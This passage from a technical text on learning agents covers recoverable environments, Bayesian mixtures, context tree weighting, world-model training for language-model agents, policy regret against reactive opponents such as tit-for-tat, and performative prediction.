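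Ryabko and Hutter illustrate the difference with an endless row of slot machines. Suppose that the first machine always pays 1, the others never pay, and an agent has walked 1,000 machines down the row. If a single action takes it back to the first machine from any distance, returning takes one step and the environment is value-stable. If it has to walk back one machine at a time, it loses another 1,000 steps. It can still reach the best long-run average, so the environment is recoverable, but the number of steps needed to return grows in proportion to the time wasted.

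Their main theorem is that, for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them. Passive environments are value-stable, and so are environments with finitely many visible states if some policy keeps returning to every state. The endless row with the quick way back is also value-stable, so the property is not limited to finite-state models.

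The policy behind the theorem alternates between exploiting one hypothesis and testing others:

1. Take as the working hypothesis an environment that the history has not ruled out. Act optimally for it until the average reward is close to the best that it allows.
2. Pick a challenger, an environment on the list with a higher best average, and act optimally for that one. Stop the trial if the rewards fall clearly short.
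3. If the higher rewards keep failing to appear, the evidence eventually rules out the challenger. If they do appear, it rules out the working hypothesis, which does not allow such a high average.
4. If both survive, return to the working hypothesis, get closer to its best average, and begin a longer trial. Otherwise replace the one that failed and continue.

In random environments, the policy rules out an environment when its weight in a mixture falls too far below its starting weight. It lowers this threshold each time the working hypothesis fails, so an environment excluded by bad luck can be considered again. The weight of the true environment never falls to zero, and from some point on the working hypothesis is the true environment or one that the agent's history cannot distinguish from it. The trials continue after that, but they barely reduce the average reward, because the policy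 waits before each trial until the possible loss is small compared with the reward already collected. This requires $d(k,\varepsilon)$ to grow more slowly than $k$.

At the lever, the policy would take rule C as its hypothesis but try resting, because rule D allows an average of 1 instead of 0.9. It would do this whatever the starting weight of rule D, and in this respect the construction resembles optimism.

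Ryabko and Hutter show that slower recovery is not enough in general. In their counterexample, button $a$ always gives a reward of 1. Button $b$ gives no reward in one version of the environment. In the others it gives 2, but only once the agent has pressed $a$ at least $s$ times and has pressed $b$ more times in a row than it has ever pressed $a$, where $s$ differs between versions. After 1,000 presses of $a$, a test takes more than 1,000 unrewarded presses of $b$, which halves the average reward so far. Because $s$ can be any number, the agent can never stop testing, and no policy is optimal in all versions. But if the designer removes the version in which $b$ never gives a reward, a suitable policy exists even though the other versions are still not value-stable, so value-stability is sufficient but not necessary.

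A weaker guarantee can be proved for environments with traps. The worst-case value of an environment is the best long-run average reward that the agent can still secure after the most harmful finite series of actions. If the agent can recover to this level fast enough in every environment of a countable class, a single policy achieves at least the worst-case value in each of them. In the two-door example the worst-case value is 0, so the guarantee is trivial. If the bad room gave a reward of 0.3 per step, the worst-case value would be 0.3.

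Leike and colleagues use a related condition that depends on how the agent discounts the future. When it holds, the total reward that Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than time. The condition is hard to meet if the discount factor is constant. With a factor of 0.99, a robot ten steps from its charging station loses almost 10% of its future value on the way back, and this fraction is the same in year 10 as on day 1. If the planning horizon slowly lengthens instead, the fraction shrinks over time. Every environment with finitely many states, possibly hidden, then meets the condition as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other.

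### Does a Bayesian learner suffice?

In his book, Ryabko conjectures that prediction, exploration and hypothesis testing are the three basic problems of inference, and that others, including reinforcement learning, might reduce to them. The construction above combines all three, using a mixture to weigh the evidence, trials to obtain it, and a threshold to decide when to rule out an environment.

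Ryabko had proved that, for prediction alone, a mixture of countably many members of a class succeeds whenever any predictor does. The 2010 paper ends with the corresponding question for agents that act. If some learner is optimal in every environment of a class, is there also a Bayesian learner that is optimal in all of them and gives positive weight to only countably many environments?

For countable classes, a partial answer already existed. As Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), if any policy achieves the best average reward in every environment of such a class as the number of steps grows, then so does the policy that maximizes expected reward under a mixture of them. Let $\Delta_\nu$ be the total reward that the Bayesian policy loses in environment $\nu$ over a fixed number of steps, compared with the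 best policy there, and $\Delta'_\nu$ the loss of some other learner. The Bayesian policy has the smallest weighted loss by definition, so for the true environment $\mu$

$$w_\mu\Delta_\mu\le\sum_\nu w_\nu\Delta_\nu\le\sum_\nu w_\nu\Delta'_\nu.$$

If the other learner never loses more than $\Delta'$, the Bayesian policy loses at most $\Delta'/w_\mu$.

In the lever example, the loss can come close to this bound. A learner that rests once and then acts on the result loses at most 0.9. Since rule D has weight 0.01, the Bayesian policy can lose at most 90 if rule D is true. With 891 steps left, the expected gain from the test is slightly too small to justify resting, so the Bayesian agent pulls throughout and loses 89.1 if rule D is true. A weight of 0.01 adds at most 6.6 bits to the loss in prediction, but it can multiply the loss by 100 when the agent has to act.

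The theorem above does not contradict the example of the discounting agent that pulls forever, even though a learner that tests the lever once does well under both rules. The theorem fixes the number of steps in advance and allows a different policy for each number. Hutter's version for a single policy with discounting requires that, after the actions the Bayesian agent has taken, good behaviour remain possible with a loss that shrinks to zero. With a constant discount factor, the first rest loses the same share of future value whenever it comes, so the condition fails. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, it will eventually exceed 890 steps, and the agent will rest.

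The theorem also does not apply to the class of all computable environments. Some of those environments contain traps, so no policy is optimal in all of them. Leike and Hutter's results on AIXI are therefore consistent with Hutter's.

Ryabko's question still seems to be open for uncountable classes. The builder would have to select countably many environments whose mixture leads to good actions in all the others. The selection that works for prediction does not help with exploration, and in the book Ryabko sees no reason to expect his theorems on mixtures to carry over directly. Leike and colleagues face a similar obstacle with Thompson sampling, because their proof divides by the starting weight of the true environment, which is usually zero when the class is a continuous range. Ryabko and Hutter also leave open when their theorem holds without countability. It cannot hold for every uncountable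 class, since all deterministic passive sequences are value-stable and no learner can predict them all.

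## Computing the predictor and keeping it up to date

A mixture predictor must update every member's weight after every observation. This is easy with a thousand response rules, but most useful classes are far larger, and no computer can run Solomonoff's mixture exactly. A builder therefore needs either a mixture whose members share most of their calculations or a neural network that approximates a mixture. The predictor must also adapt as the agent's behaviour changes.

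### Context tree weighting

The best-known mixture of the shared kind is context tree weighting, which *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) introduced for compressing data. B. Ryabko's predictor, described earlier, mixes over lengths of memory, and each member looks back a fixed number of steps. In a context tree, the number of steps can depend on what happened. For example, the next state of a light may depend only on the latest observation if that was "on", but on the latest two if the latest was "off". The light then has three contexts: "on", "off after on" and "off after off". They form a tree that branches on the latest observation and then, if that was "off", on the one before it. The mixture contains every such tree up to a maximum depth $D$.

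Each node of the full tree stands for one context and counts how often the light then stayed off ($a$) and came on ($b$). The node's forecast of a light is

$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}.$$

This is the *KT estimator*, after Krichevsky and Trofimov. It is Laplace's rule with 1/2 added to each count instead of 1. After four lights in a row, it gives another light probability 0.9, while Laplace's rule gives 0.83. On any sequence of $n$ observations, its total loss is at most $\frac12\log_2n+1$ bits more than that of the best fixed probability, or about 6 bits more for a thousand observations. For Laplace's rule, the limit is about 10 bits.

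Let $K_s$ be the probability that the KT estimator at node $s$ gives to all the observations made in that context. At the deepest nodes, the weighted probability $P_s$ equals $K_s$. Everywhere else it is

$$P_s=\tfrac12K_s+\tfrac12P_{s,\text{off}}\,P_{s,\text{on}},$$

where the two factors on the right belong to the nodes that look one observation further back. Half the weight therefore goes to the hypothesis that older observations make no difference in this context, and half to the hypotheses under which they do. The value at the root is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

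A tree of depth one is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a light is initially off and switches at each of the next eight steps, so it comes on four times and goes off four times.

| Node | Times off | Times on | KT probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root (ignores the past) | 4 | 4 | 0.00107 |
| After "off" | 0 | 4 | 0.273 |
| After "on" | 4 | 0 | 0.273 |

The root's weighted probability is $\frac12\cdot0.00107+\frac12\cdot0.273\cdot0.273=0.0379$, a total log loss of 4.72 bits. A predictor that always used the latest observation would have lost 3.74 bits, and one that ignored it would have lost 9.87. The predictor that uses the latest observation now has 98.6% of the weight. Since the light is off, the mixture predicts that it will come on with probability $0.986\cdot0.9+0.014\cdot0.5=0.89$.

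At depth two, each factor in the product is itself a sum of two terms, so multiplying everything out gives five terms, one for each possible tree. Each further level squares the number of trees and adds one, so there are 26 at depth three, 677 at depth four and about $2^{602}$ at depth ten. The computer never has to list these trees. A new observation changes the counts only at the nodes that match the recent past, which are the root, the node for the latest observation, the node for the latest two, and so on. At depth ten that makes eleven nodes. The formula reuses the old values for all other branches.

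The halves in the formula also determine the starting weights. Every decision to branch or to stop costs one bit, except at the maximum depth, where no choice remains. The tree with three contexts takes five decisions (two to branch and three to stop), so with $D\ge3$ its starting weight is 1/32. In general, if a tree has $m$ contexts and costs $\Gamma$ bits, the mixture's extra loss compared with that tree, using the best possible probability in each context, is at most

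$$\Gamma+m\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac nm+1\right)$$

bits for any sequence of $n\ge m$ observations. For the tree with three contexts and a thousand observations, this comes to 20.6 bits.

This bound is the same whether the maximum depth is 3 or 100, so having too many counts to fill is less of a problem with long windows. Context tree weighting still keeps those counts, but gives them little weight until they predict better than the counts for shorter contexts. Each observation adds at most $D+1$ nodes to the tree. Willems and colleagues also report a later version with no depth limit, whose average loss converges to the lowest possible on every stationary ergodic process.

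### An agent built on context trees

In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Joel Veness and colleagues adapted this method for agents. They encoded every action, observation and reward as a string of bits and used one context tree for each bit of the observation and reward. The bits of an action extend the context but do not change any count, so the predictor treats actions as inputs rather than evidence, as the section on interventions recommends.

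The small table above also applies to this version. If the newest bit of the context shows whether the agent pulled a lever, the same counts describe an agent that pulled four times and saw a light each time, then rested four times and saw no light. The predicted probability of a light is then 0.89 after a pull and 0.11 after a rest.

To choose an action, the agent uses the predictor to simulate several hundred possible futures. Each simulation alternates between choosing an action and drawing an observation from the forecast. The agent favours actions that did well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and chooses at random once a simulation goes beyond the futures explored so far. The program also updates the context trees with the simulated observations, so that the agent can plan for what it would know by each step, and reverses these updates afterwards.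 The search covers only 2 to 12 steps, which leaves out most of the long-run value of exploring. To compensate, the agent also takes random actions at a slowly falling rate.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules. On the eight smaller tasks, it came close to the best possible reward and matched or beat two earlier learning agents. The table shows five of these eight tasks. The last column shows results for a simpler planner that uses the same predictor but compares only first actions, with random play after that.

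| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Rock-paper-scissors is an example of how the agent gains by predicting a reactive environment. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning a round with rock it always plays rock again. The best policy is to keep playing scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. On average, one round in four is a certain win and the others break even, so the best average reward is 0.25. The agent reached this by learning that losing to rock makes the opponent's next move predictable.

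In the extended tiger task, the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting, stand up, and then open the door the tiger is not behind. Only the full search found this sequence. On most of the other tasks the simpler planner did almost as well, and Veness and colleagues conclude that in their tests an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

The ninth task was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

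These results date from about 2010. Veness and colleagues prove that the forecasts converge if the environment's rule is fixed and depends only on a limited number of recent steps. If an accurate forecast needs a very large tree, the agent needs a prohibitive amount of experience. The researchers also thought it unrealistic to use the method on real images or sound.

The counts also give old observations as much weight as new ones, so the estimate adapts slowly when the probabilities change, and a deeper tree doesn't help. Suppose the chance of a light after a pull is 0.9 for the first thousand pulls and then drops to 0.8. The estimate falls to 0.81 only after another 9,000 pulls.

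### Training a network to behave like a mixture

A neural network can learn to forecast as a mixture does, without storing any weights for its members. The builder draws a process $\mu$ with probability $w_\mu$, generates a sequence from it, trains the network on the log loss of its forecasts, and repeats this many times with new draws. The network receives only the sequences, not the identity of the processes. Averaged over all the draws, the sequences follow the mixture $\rho=\sum_\mu w_\mu\mu$. The expected loss of a network $q$ is therefore

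$$\sum_\mu w_\mu\,\mathbf E_\mu\log_2\frac1{q(x_1\ldots x_n)}=\mathbf E_\rho\log_2\frac1{\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)}+L_n(\rho,q).$$

The loss depends on the network only through the total KL divergence $L_n(\rho,q)$, which is zero only if $q$ makes the same forecasts as $\rho$. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore makes the same forecasts as the Bayesian mixture $\rho$, whose prior weights are the frequencies of the processes in the training data.

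For example, suppose that every training sequence comes from a new coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A third of the sequences then begin with two heads, and a quarter begin with three. After two heads, the next toss is heads in three quarters of the cases, so a network that minimizes its log loss forecasts 3/4. Laplace's rule gives the same forecast, although nobody programmed the rule into the network.

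Similarly, a builder could sample context trees according to the starting weights described above and train a network on the sequences they generate. If the probabilities within each context are drawn from the distribution behind the KT estimator, the ideal network would make the same predictions as context tree weighting. This is a good test of a training method because the builder can calculate the exact mixture and measure how far the network falls short of it.

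The equation describes the best possible network, but training may not find it, and a real network has limited capacity and a limited window of history. The equation also does not determine forecasts on sequences that no process in the training data could have produced. For an agent, the builder should apply the log loss only to the observations, and the actions in the training data must not depend on which process the builder drew, for the reasons given in the section on interventions.

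After training, such a network adapts without changing its parameters, because the history is part of its input. Run and Ding survey agents that work this way under the name *in-context reinforcement learning*. One method trains a network on the complete histories of a learning algorithm, including its poor early performance, so that the network continues improving when given the start of a new history.

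Whether the network adapts to change depends on whether its training data contained any. Suppose a light comes on at each step with probability either 0.9 or 0.2. One network trains on sequences in which the probability never changes, and another on sequences in which it has a 1% chance of switching at each step. Both then receive a sequence of 100 steps in which the light is on 90 times, including the last ten, followed by three steps in which it is off.

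If both networks make the ideal forecasts for their training data, the one trained without changes still gives the next light a probability of 0.90. The 100 earlier steps supplied 165 bits of evidence for the higher probability, and each dark step removes only 3. If the true probability has dropped to 0.2, it takes about 84 steps to cancel that evidence. The network trained with changes lowers its forecast from 0.89 to 0.29 within the three dark steps, because it can never give much more than a 99% chance that the old probability still applies. However, it will sometimes treat a chance run of dark steps as a change.

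The rate of change in the training data therefore acts as an assumption about the world, and if the builder gets it wrong, the network will forget too slowly or too quickly. Run and Ding add that the usual tests don't reveal this problem, because a network can do well on new tasks and improve with a longer history, and still fail to recover from a change in the middle of a task. They recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a change and how much outdated history harms it, and they list a theory of limited or outdated context among the open problems.

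### Why a good model goes stale

Many agents learn a model of one environment from their own experience. Even if the environment never changes, the model can become less accurate when the agent's policy changes, because the agent may spend more time in situations the model predicts poorly. Suppose a robot's model predicts 99% of transitions correctly in the corridors and 60% in the workshop. While the robot spends 95% of its time in the corridors, the model is right 97% of the time. If a new policy sends the robot to the workshop for 80% of its time, the model's accuracy falls to 68%.

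Planning makes small errors larger. A model that predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, gets 20 steps in a row right with probability 0.82 and 50 steps with probability 0.61. More generally, suppose that no one-step forecast misjudges the probability of any event by more than $\varepsilon$. The forecast for step $h$ of a plan can then be off by up to $h\varepsilon$, because the simulated future may have gone wrong at any of the $h$ steps. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the total reward over $H$ steps is at most

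$$\varepsilon\,(1+2+\cdots+H)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}2.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.55 for a plan of 10 steps and 12.75 for a plan of 50, which is about a quarter of the largest possible reward. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent problems.

A planner also tends to choose the plans the model overrates. Suppose ten routes take equally long, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one minute. The route that looks fastest will on average take 1.5 minutes longer than predicted. If the model has little data on some routes, its errors there are larger, and the planner is even more likely to pick one of them by mistake.

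The usual remedy is to collect data with the current policy, retrain the model on it, improve the policy with the new model, and repeat. This reduces the model's errors in the situations the agent reaches. Planning fewer steps ahead also helps.

### Updating the model along with the policy

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested both remedies on language-model agents. They started from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy in small steps and trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how likely the current policy is to succeed from a given situation. The agents were versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. They worked on household tasks in ALFWorld and harder science tasks in ScienceWorld, and received a reward only for completing a task.

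Their method, WM-PPO, adds a separate world model that predicts the next observation:

1. At each step of an episode, the policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts what would follow each different action, and the critic estimates the chance of success from there.
3. Training makes the action with the highest estimate more likely. It also moves the critic's estimate for the present situation towards the average of the four.
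4. For every task, the agent goes back to three randomly chosen steps, tries a different action at each and plays on to the end. The results show how often the model and critic preferred the better action, and training gives their later preferences more or less weight accordingly.
5. The world model trains on the transitions that the agent has just experienced.

The plans are only one step long, so errors have no chance to accumulate. After training, the policy acts alone.

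Imperfect predictions can still help an agent choose actions. In a preliminary test on ALFWorld, a world model exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. When the agent chose among its four proposals by majority vote, it completed 56.9% of the tasks. Choosing by the critic's estimates raised this to 66.4% with the predicted observations and 70.4% with the real next observations.

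To measure the effect of updating, Gao and colleagues also trained an agent that kept its initial world model throughout. They compared it with a version of WM-PPO that updates the world model but omits the extra critic training. The table shows the results on ScienceWorld. A preference counts as correct if the action with the higher estimate led to the better real outcome, and the figures cover only cases where the outcomes differed and the estimates were far apart.

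| Training iterations | Exact predictions, updated model | Exact predictions, fixed model | Correct preferences, updated model | Correct preferences, fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–24 | 84% | 81% | 72% | 67% |
| 25–36 | 86% | 80% | 79% | 75% |
| 37–48 | 86% | 74% | 88% | 53% |
| 49–60 | 85% | 68% | 93% | 64% |

Neither ScienceWorld's rules nor the fixed model changed during training, so the fall from 81% to 68% must come from the agent, whose new policy took it to situations that the model predicted less well. The example of the robot and the workshop shows the same effect.

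The gap between the two models is harder to interpret, since Gao and colleagues scored each model on the situations that its own policy reached. One policy may have reached situations that are easier to predict. Scoring both models on the same situations would separate this effect from a difference between the models themselves. The comparison also uses only one run of the fixed model. The updated model's exact predictions come from three runs, and its preferences come from the one run that had the same random seed as the fixed model's.

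The success rates on new tasks at the end of training were as follows:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with 60% more episodes | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| PPO with the alternative actions of step 4, but no world model | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Fixed world model | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Updated world model | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Updated world model and extra critic training (full WM-PPO) | 87.5% | 52.9% |

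The full method raised the success rate by 24 percentage points on ALFWorld and nearly 14 on ScienceWorld compared with PPO, using a similar number of real steps. But those gains combine the effects of several changes. Without extra critic training, updating the world model instead of keeping it fixed raised the success rate by 12 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on ScienceWorld. The fixed model did no better in either environment than trying the alternative actions without a world model.

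On ScienceWorld, an outdated model seems to have done little harm either, probably because of the checks against real outcomes. When the fixed model's preferences stopped agreeing with the results, their weight repeatedly fell to zero and training went back to something close to ordinary PPO. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues kept updating the world model but gave every preference full weight throughout, and success was 44.0%, compared with 54.9% with the checks. Checking a model against real outcomes is therefore worthwhile even if the model is retrained all the time.

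On ALFWorld, just playing more episodes achieved most of the gain. WM-PPO also used about three to four times as much GPU time as PPO with a similar number of real steps. It makes the most sense where real interaction is slow or expensive. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the three PPO runs on ALFWorld ranged from 52.2% to 70.1%.

### Looking facts up

Retraining is too slow when the relevant facts change every hour, as in a company's customer records. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let the predictor consult the real system instead. To predict what would happen if an agent deleted a file, for example, a language model searches the live system with read-only tools. It then works out the response the deletion would produce, running a short program if the text has to be exact. Because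 these searches don't change the system, the agent can compare many plans in parallel before carrying one out.

The predictor can also use each answer to decide what to look up next. Suppose a customer record points to one of ten accounts, the account points to one of ten policies, and the policy points to one of ten exceptions. The exception determines the response. Following the chain takes four lookups. A predictor that must choose all its lookups in advance would have to cover most of the thousand possible chains to be reliable.

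In simulated customer service, app and office tasks, agents that used this method to choose among plans succeeded more often than agents with a trained world model, by an average of 12.36 percentage points across the settings where both were available. The method requires safe ways to read the relevant facts. For example, an agent can look up whether a customer has paid, but not how a robot's wheels will behave on ice.

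### Time as an input

If the environment drifts in a regular way, a predictor can learn the drift. To do this, *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) gives the predictor the time as well as the agent's position, and encodes the time as waves of different frequencies, which makes repeating patterns easy to learn.

The agent fits two predictors to its experience. One forecasts the immediate loss (the reward with its sign reversed) at a given place and time, and the other forecasts the total later loss from there. To choose a move, the agent considers every possible path over the next few steps and adds the forecast losses along each path to the forecast of all later loss from its end. With three possible moves and six steps, there are only 729 paths. The agent usually takes the first move of one of the paths with the lowest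 total forecast loss.

Bai and colleagues tested this on a track of seven cells with food at two of them, three cells apart. Every ten steps, a reward of 1 appears at one food cell and then decays, and the same happens at the other five steps later. A predictor that knows only the position can forecast only an average reward for each cell. If it also receives the time as an input, it can forecast when the reward will appear at the other food cell, so the agent can set out three steps early. Standard reinforcement learning methods did poorly on this task, and Bai and colleagues report that even versions given the time took orders of magnitude longer to learn it.

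They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, this kind of learning approaches the best possible policy in the long run. One assumption is that past losses eventually become a reliable guide to future losses, which rules out changes that could not be predicted from the past. The theorem does not specify how long learning takes.

In the foraging test, the food follows its schedule wherever the agent goes, so time is the right input. Time would also work for the corroding lever from an earlier section, but not for the lever that wears out with use. A predictor given only the time would learn how fast that lever wore at the agent's old rate of pulling, so its forecasts would be wrong as soon as the agent pulled more or less often.

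## Predicting an environment that contains other learners

The worn lever in the previous section responds to how often the agent has pulled it, but it does not learn. Other people and programs may watch an agent and adjust their own behaviour to it. An agent among them has to predict how they would treat it if it changed its behaviour, and they may be trying to predict the agent too.

### Playing against tit-for-tat

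In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. When the game is repeated, a player using the *tit-for-tat* strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Suppose an agent has cooperated in 80% of its rounds against tit-for-tat, so its opponent has also cooperated in about 80%. A predictor that models the opponent as a biased coin forecasts cooperation with probability 0.8. Under this forecast, the expected payoff is $0.8\cdot5+0.2\cdot1=4.2$ points for defecting and $0.8\cdot3=2.4$ for cooperating, so the agent starts to defect. But steady defection earns only 1 point a round after the first, while steady cooperation earns 3.

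The predicted probability $p$ that the opponent cooperates soon falls as the opponent defects more often. This doesn't correct the mistake, because defecting appears to be worth $1+p$ points more than cooperating, whatever the value of $p$.

If the predictor takes the agent's previous move as an input, its forecasts become perfect. The agent must still plan at least two rounds ahead to benefit. When tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, defecting gains 2 points in that round, but an agent that then returns to cooperating loses 3 in the next.

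### Ordinary regret and policy regret

The usual way to score a learning agent hides this mistake. Its *ordinary regret* is the difference between its total reward and what the best single action would have earned against the moves that the opponent actually made. *Policy regret* instead asks what that action would have earned if the agent had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. Over 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank the agents in opposite orders:

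| Agent | Points | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Always cooperates | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Let $r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$, which may depend on all the agent's actions so far. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret with losses. With rewards, it becomes

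$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a,\ldots,a)\;-\;\mathbf E\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t).$$

The first sum in ordinary regret uses $r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},a)$, the reward for secretly playing $a$ while the opponent still reacts to the agent's real moves, which is impossible. Arora and colleagues point out that an agent can keep its ordinary regret low by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad.

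No agent can keep its policy regret low against every opponent. In Arora and colleagues' proof, the opponent responds only to the agent's first move. One first move leads to the maximum loss in every later round, and any other leads to no loss. If the agent chooses its first move by tossing a coin between two actions, its expected loss is half the available reward, even though its ordinary regret is zero. The two-door problem has the same structure, with a trap in place of the opponent.

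The result changes if the opponent's memory is bounded, so that the reward depends only on the agent's latest action and the $m$ actions before it. For tit-for-tat, $m=1$. Arora and colleagues take any learning algorithm with low ordinary regret, make it repeat each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, and give it only the batch's average reward. With batches of 75 rounds against tit-for-tat, a batch of defection averages at most 1.05 points and a batch of cooperation at least 2.96, so the algorithm can learn that cooperation is better.

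If the original algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret of the new one, for rewards between 0 and 1, is at most

$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer batches leave fewer chances to learn, while shorter ones give more weight to the opponent's reaction to the previous batch. With the best batch length, the policy regret of EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing among slot-machine levers, grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, the bound guarantees about 2.8 points a round, but over 1,000 rounds it guarantees no more than always defecting would earn.

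Arora and colleagues compare bounded memory to the fast recovery that Ryabko and Hutter require of an environment. Both conditions let the agent make up for early mistakes. Unlike Ryabko and Hutter's construction, the batching method runs on a real computer and has a finite-time bound.

### Choosing among whole strategies

An agent may want to compare strategies more complex than repeating one action. An earlier paper by de Farias and Megiddo, *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, gives the agent a list of "experts", each of which recommends a move after every history. Standard methods for expert advice estimate how each expert would have done against the opponent's recorded moves, so in the prisoner's dilemma they learn to defect.

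One algorithm credits an expert only with the rewards the agent earned while following it. The agent follows an expert for one round the first time it is selected, two rounds the second time, and so on. At the start of phase $i$, the algorithm picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$, and otherwise picks the one with the best average reward so far. If the experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect", the agent's average reward against tit-for-tat ends up at least as high as that of always cooperating.

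The guarantee requires a *flexible* opponent, meaning that the average reward from following an expert approaches the same value after any history, and does so fast enough. An opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever is not flexible, because trying "always defect" once permanently ends its cooperation. De Farias and Megiddo also describe an opponent in a coin-matching game who becomes completely predictable only if the player opens with a secret string of moves. If the string has ten moves, a player who guesses has a one in 1,024 chance of getting it right and cannot try again. De Farias and Megiddo (2004) therefore argue in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* that such environments need both more careful exploration and a subtler definition of an expert's value.

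Even an opponent with a short memory can be too hard to learn about when the agent has many possible strategies. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games in which each episode passes through several states and the opponent responds to the agent's whole policy. In one example, a government sets tax rates and citizens may move away in response. If there are ten states, ten steps and two actions, the agent has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies. Even if the opponent follows a fixed rule and considers only the current policy, its responses to different policies can be unrelated, so the agent would have to try almost every policy.

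Learning becomes feasible if the opponent is also *consistent*, meaning it responds similarly to similar policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora then achieve a policy regret that grows only as $\sqrt T$. A designer therefore has to assume both that the opponent forgets and that what the agent learns from one policy carries over to others.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such forecasts *performative*. The usual response is to retrain the predictor when its forecasts go wrong, but each new version changes the data again.

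Suppose a video platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch, so that a video's average daily viewing is 10 hours plus half the forecast. If the first forecast is 0, viewing is 10 hours. A predictor retrained on this result forecasts 10, and viewing rises to 15 hours. The next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20, where forecast and outcome agree. If viewing is instead 10 hours plus 1.5 times the forecast, retraining gives forecasts of 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, which grow without limit.

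Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the response to a change of model is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss function. For squared error in the video example, this means the factor must be below 1. They also show that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is missing. For example, if the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

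A forecast is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce. Suppose the bank's high-risk applicants default with probability

$$0.7+0.25\,(f-0.5),$$

where $f$ is the bank's forecast. The stable forecast is 0.767, which is exactly right. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.9, although only 80% of the applicants then default. Its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable forecast. By exaggerating, the bank pushes more people into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. (These are Perdomo and colleagues' formulas for a biased coin, with numbers chosen for the bank.)

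Both kinds of forecast have drawbacks. A designer who minimizes the error over all consequences of the forecast may reward the predictor for steering people, while a stable forecast does not account for better situations that a different forecast would bring about. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which stable forecasts have the highest possible error.

Accuracy alone is easier to achieve than economists once thought. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn *calibrated* forecasts, in which events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, whenever forecasts affect only the outcome and not the other data. The forecaster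 may have to randomize, but people's response can be any function of the forecast, including one with sudden jumps.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose an event always happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then calibrated, but announcing 1/2 makes the event as unpredictable as a coin toss, while announcing 1 makes it certain. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can pass every test of calibration and still have the largest error of any forecast.

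### Strong feedback

The factor of 1.5 in the video example is not necessarily fatal to retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared forecast to the loss. If the outcome averages $s+\beta f$, each round of retraining then replaces the forecast $f$ with

$$\frac{s+\beta f}{1+\delta}.$$

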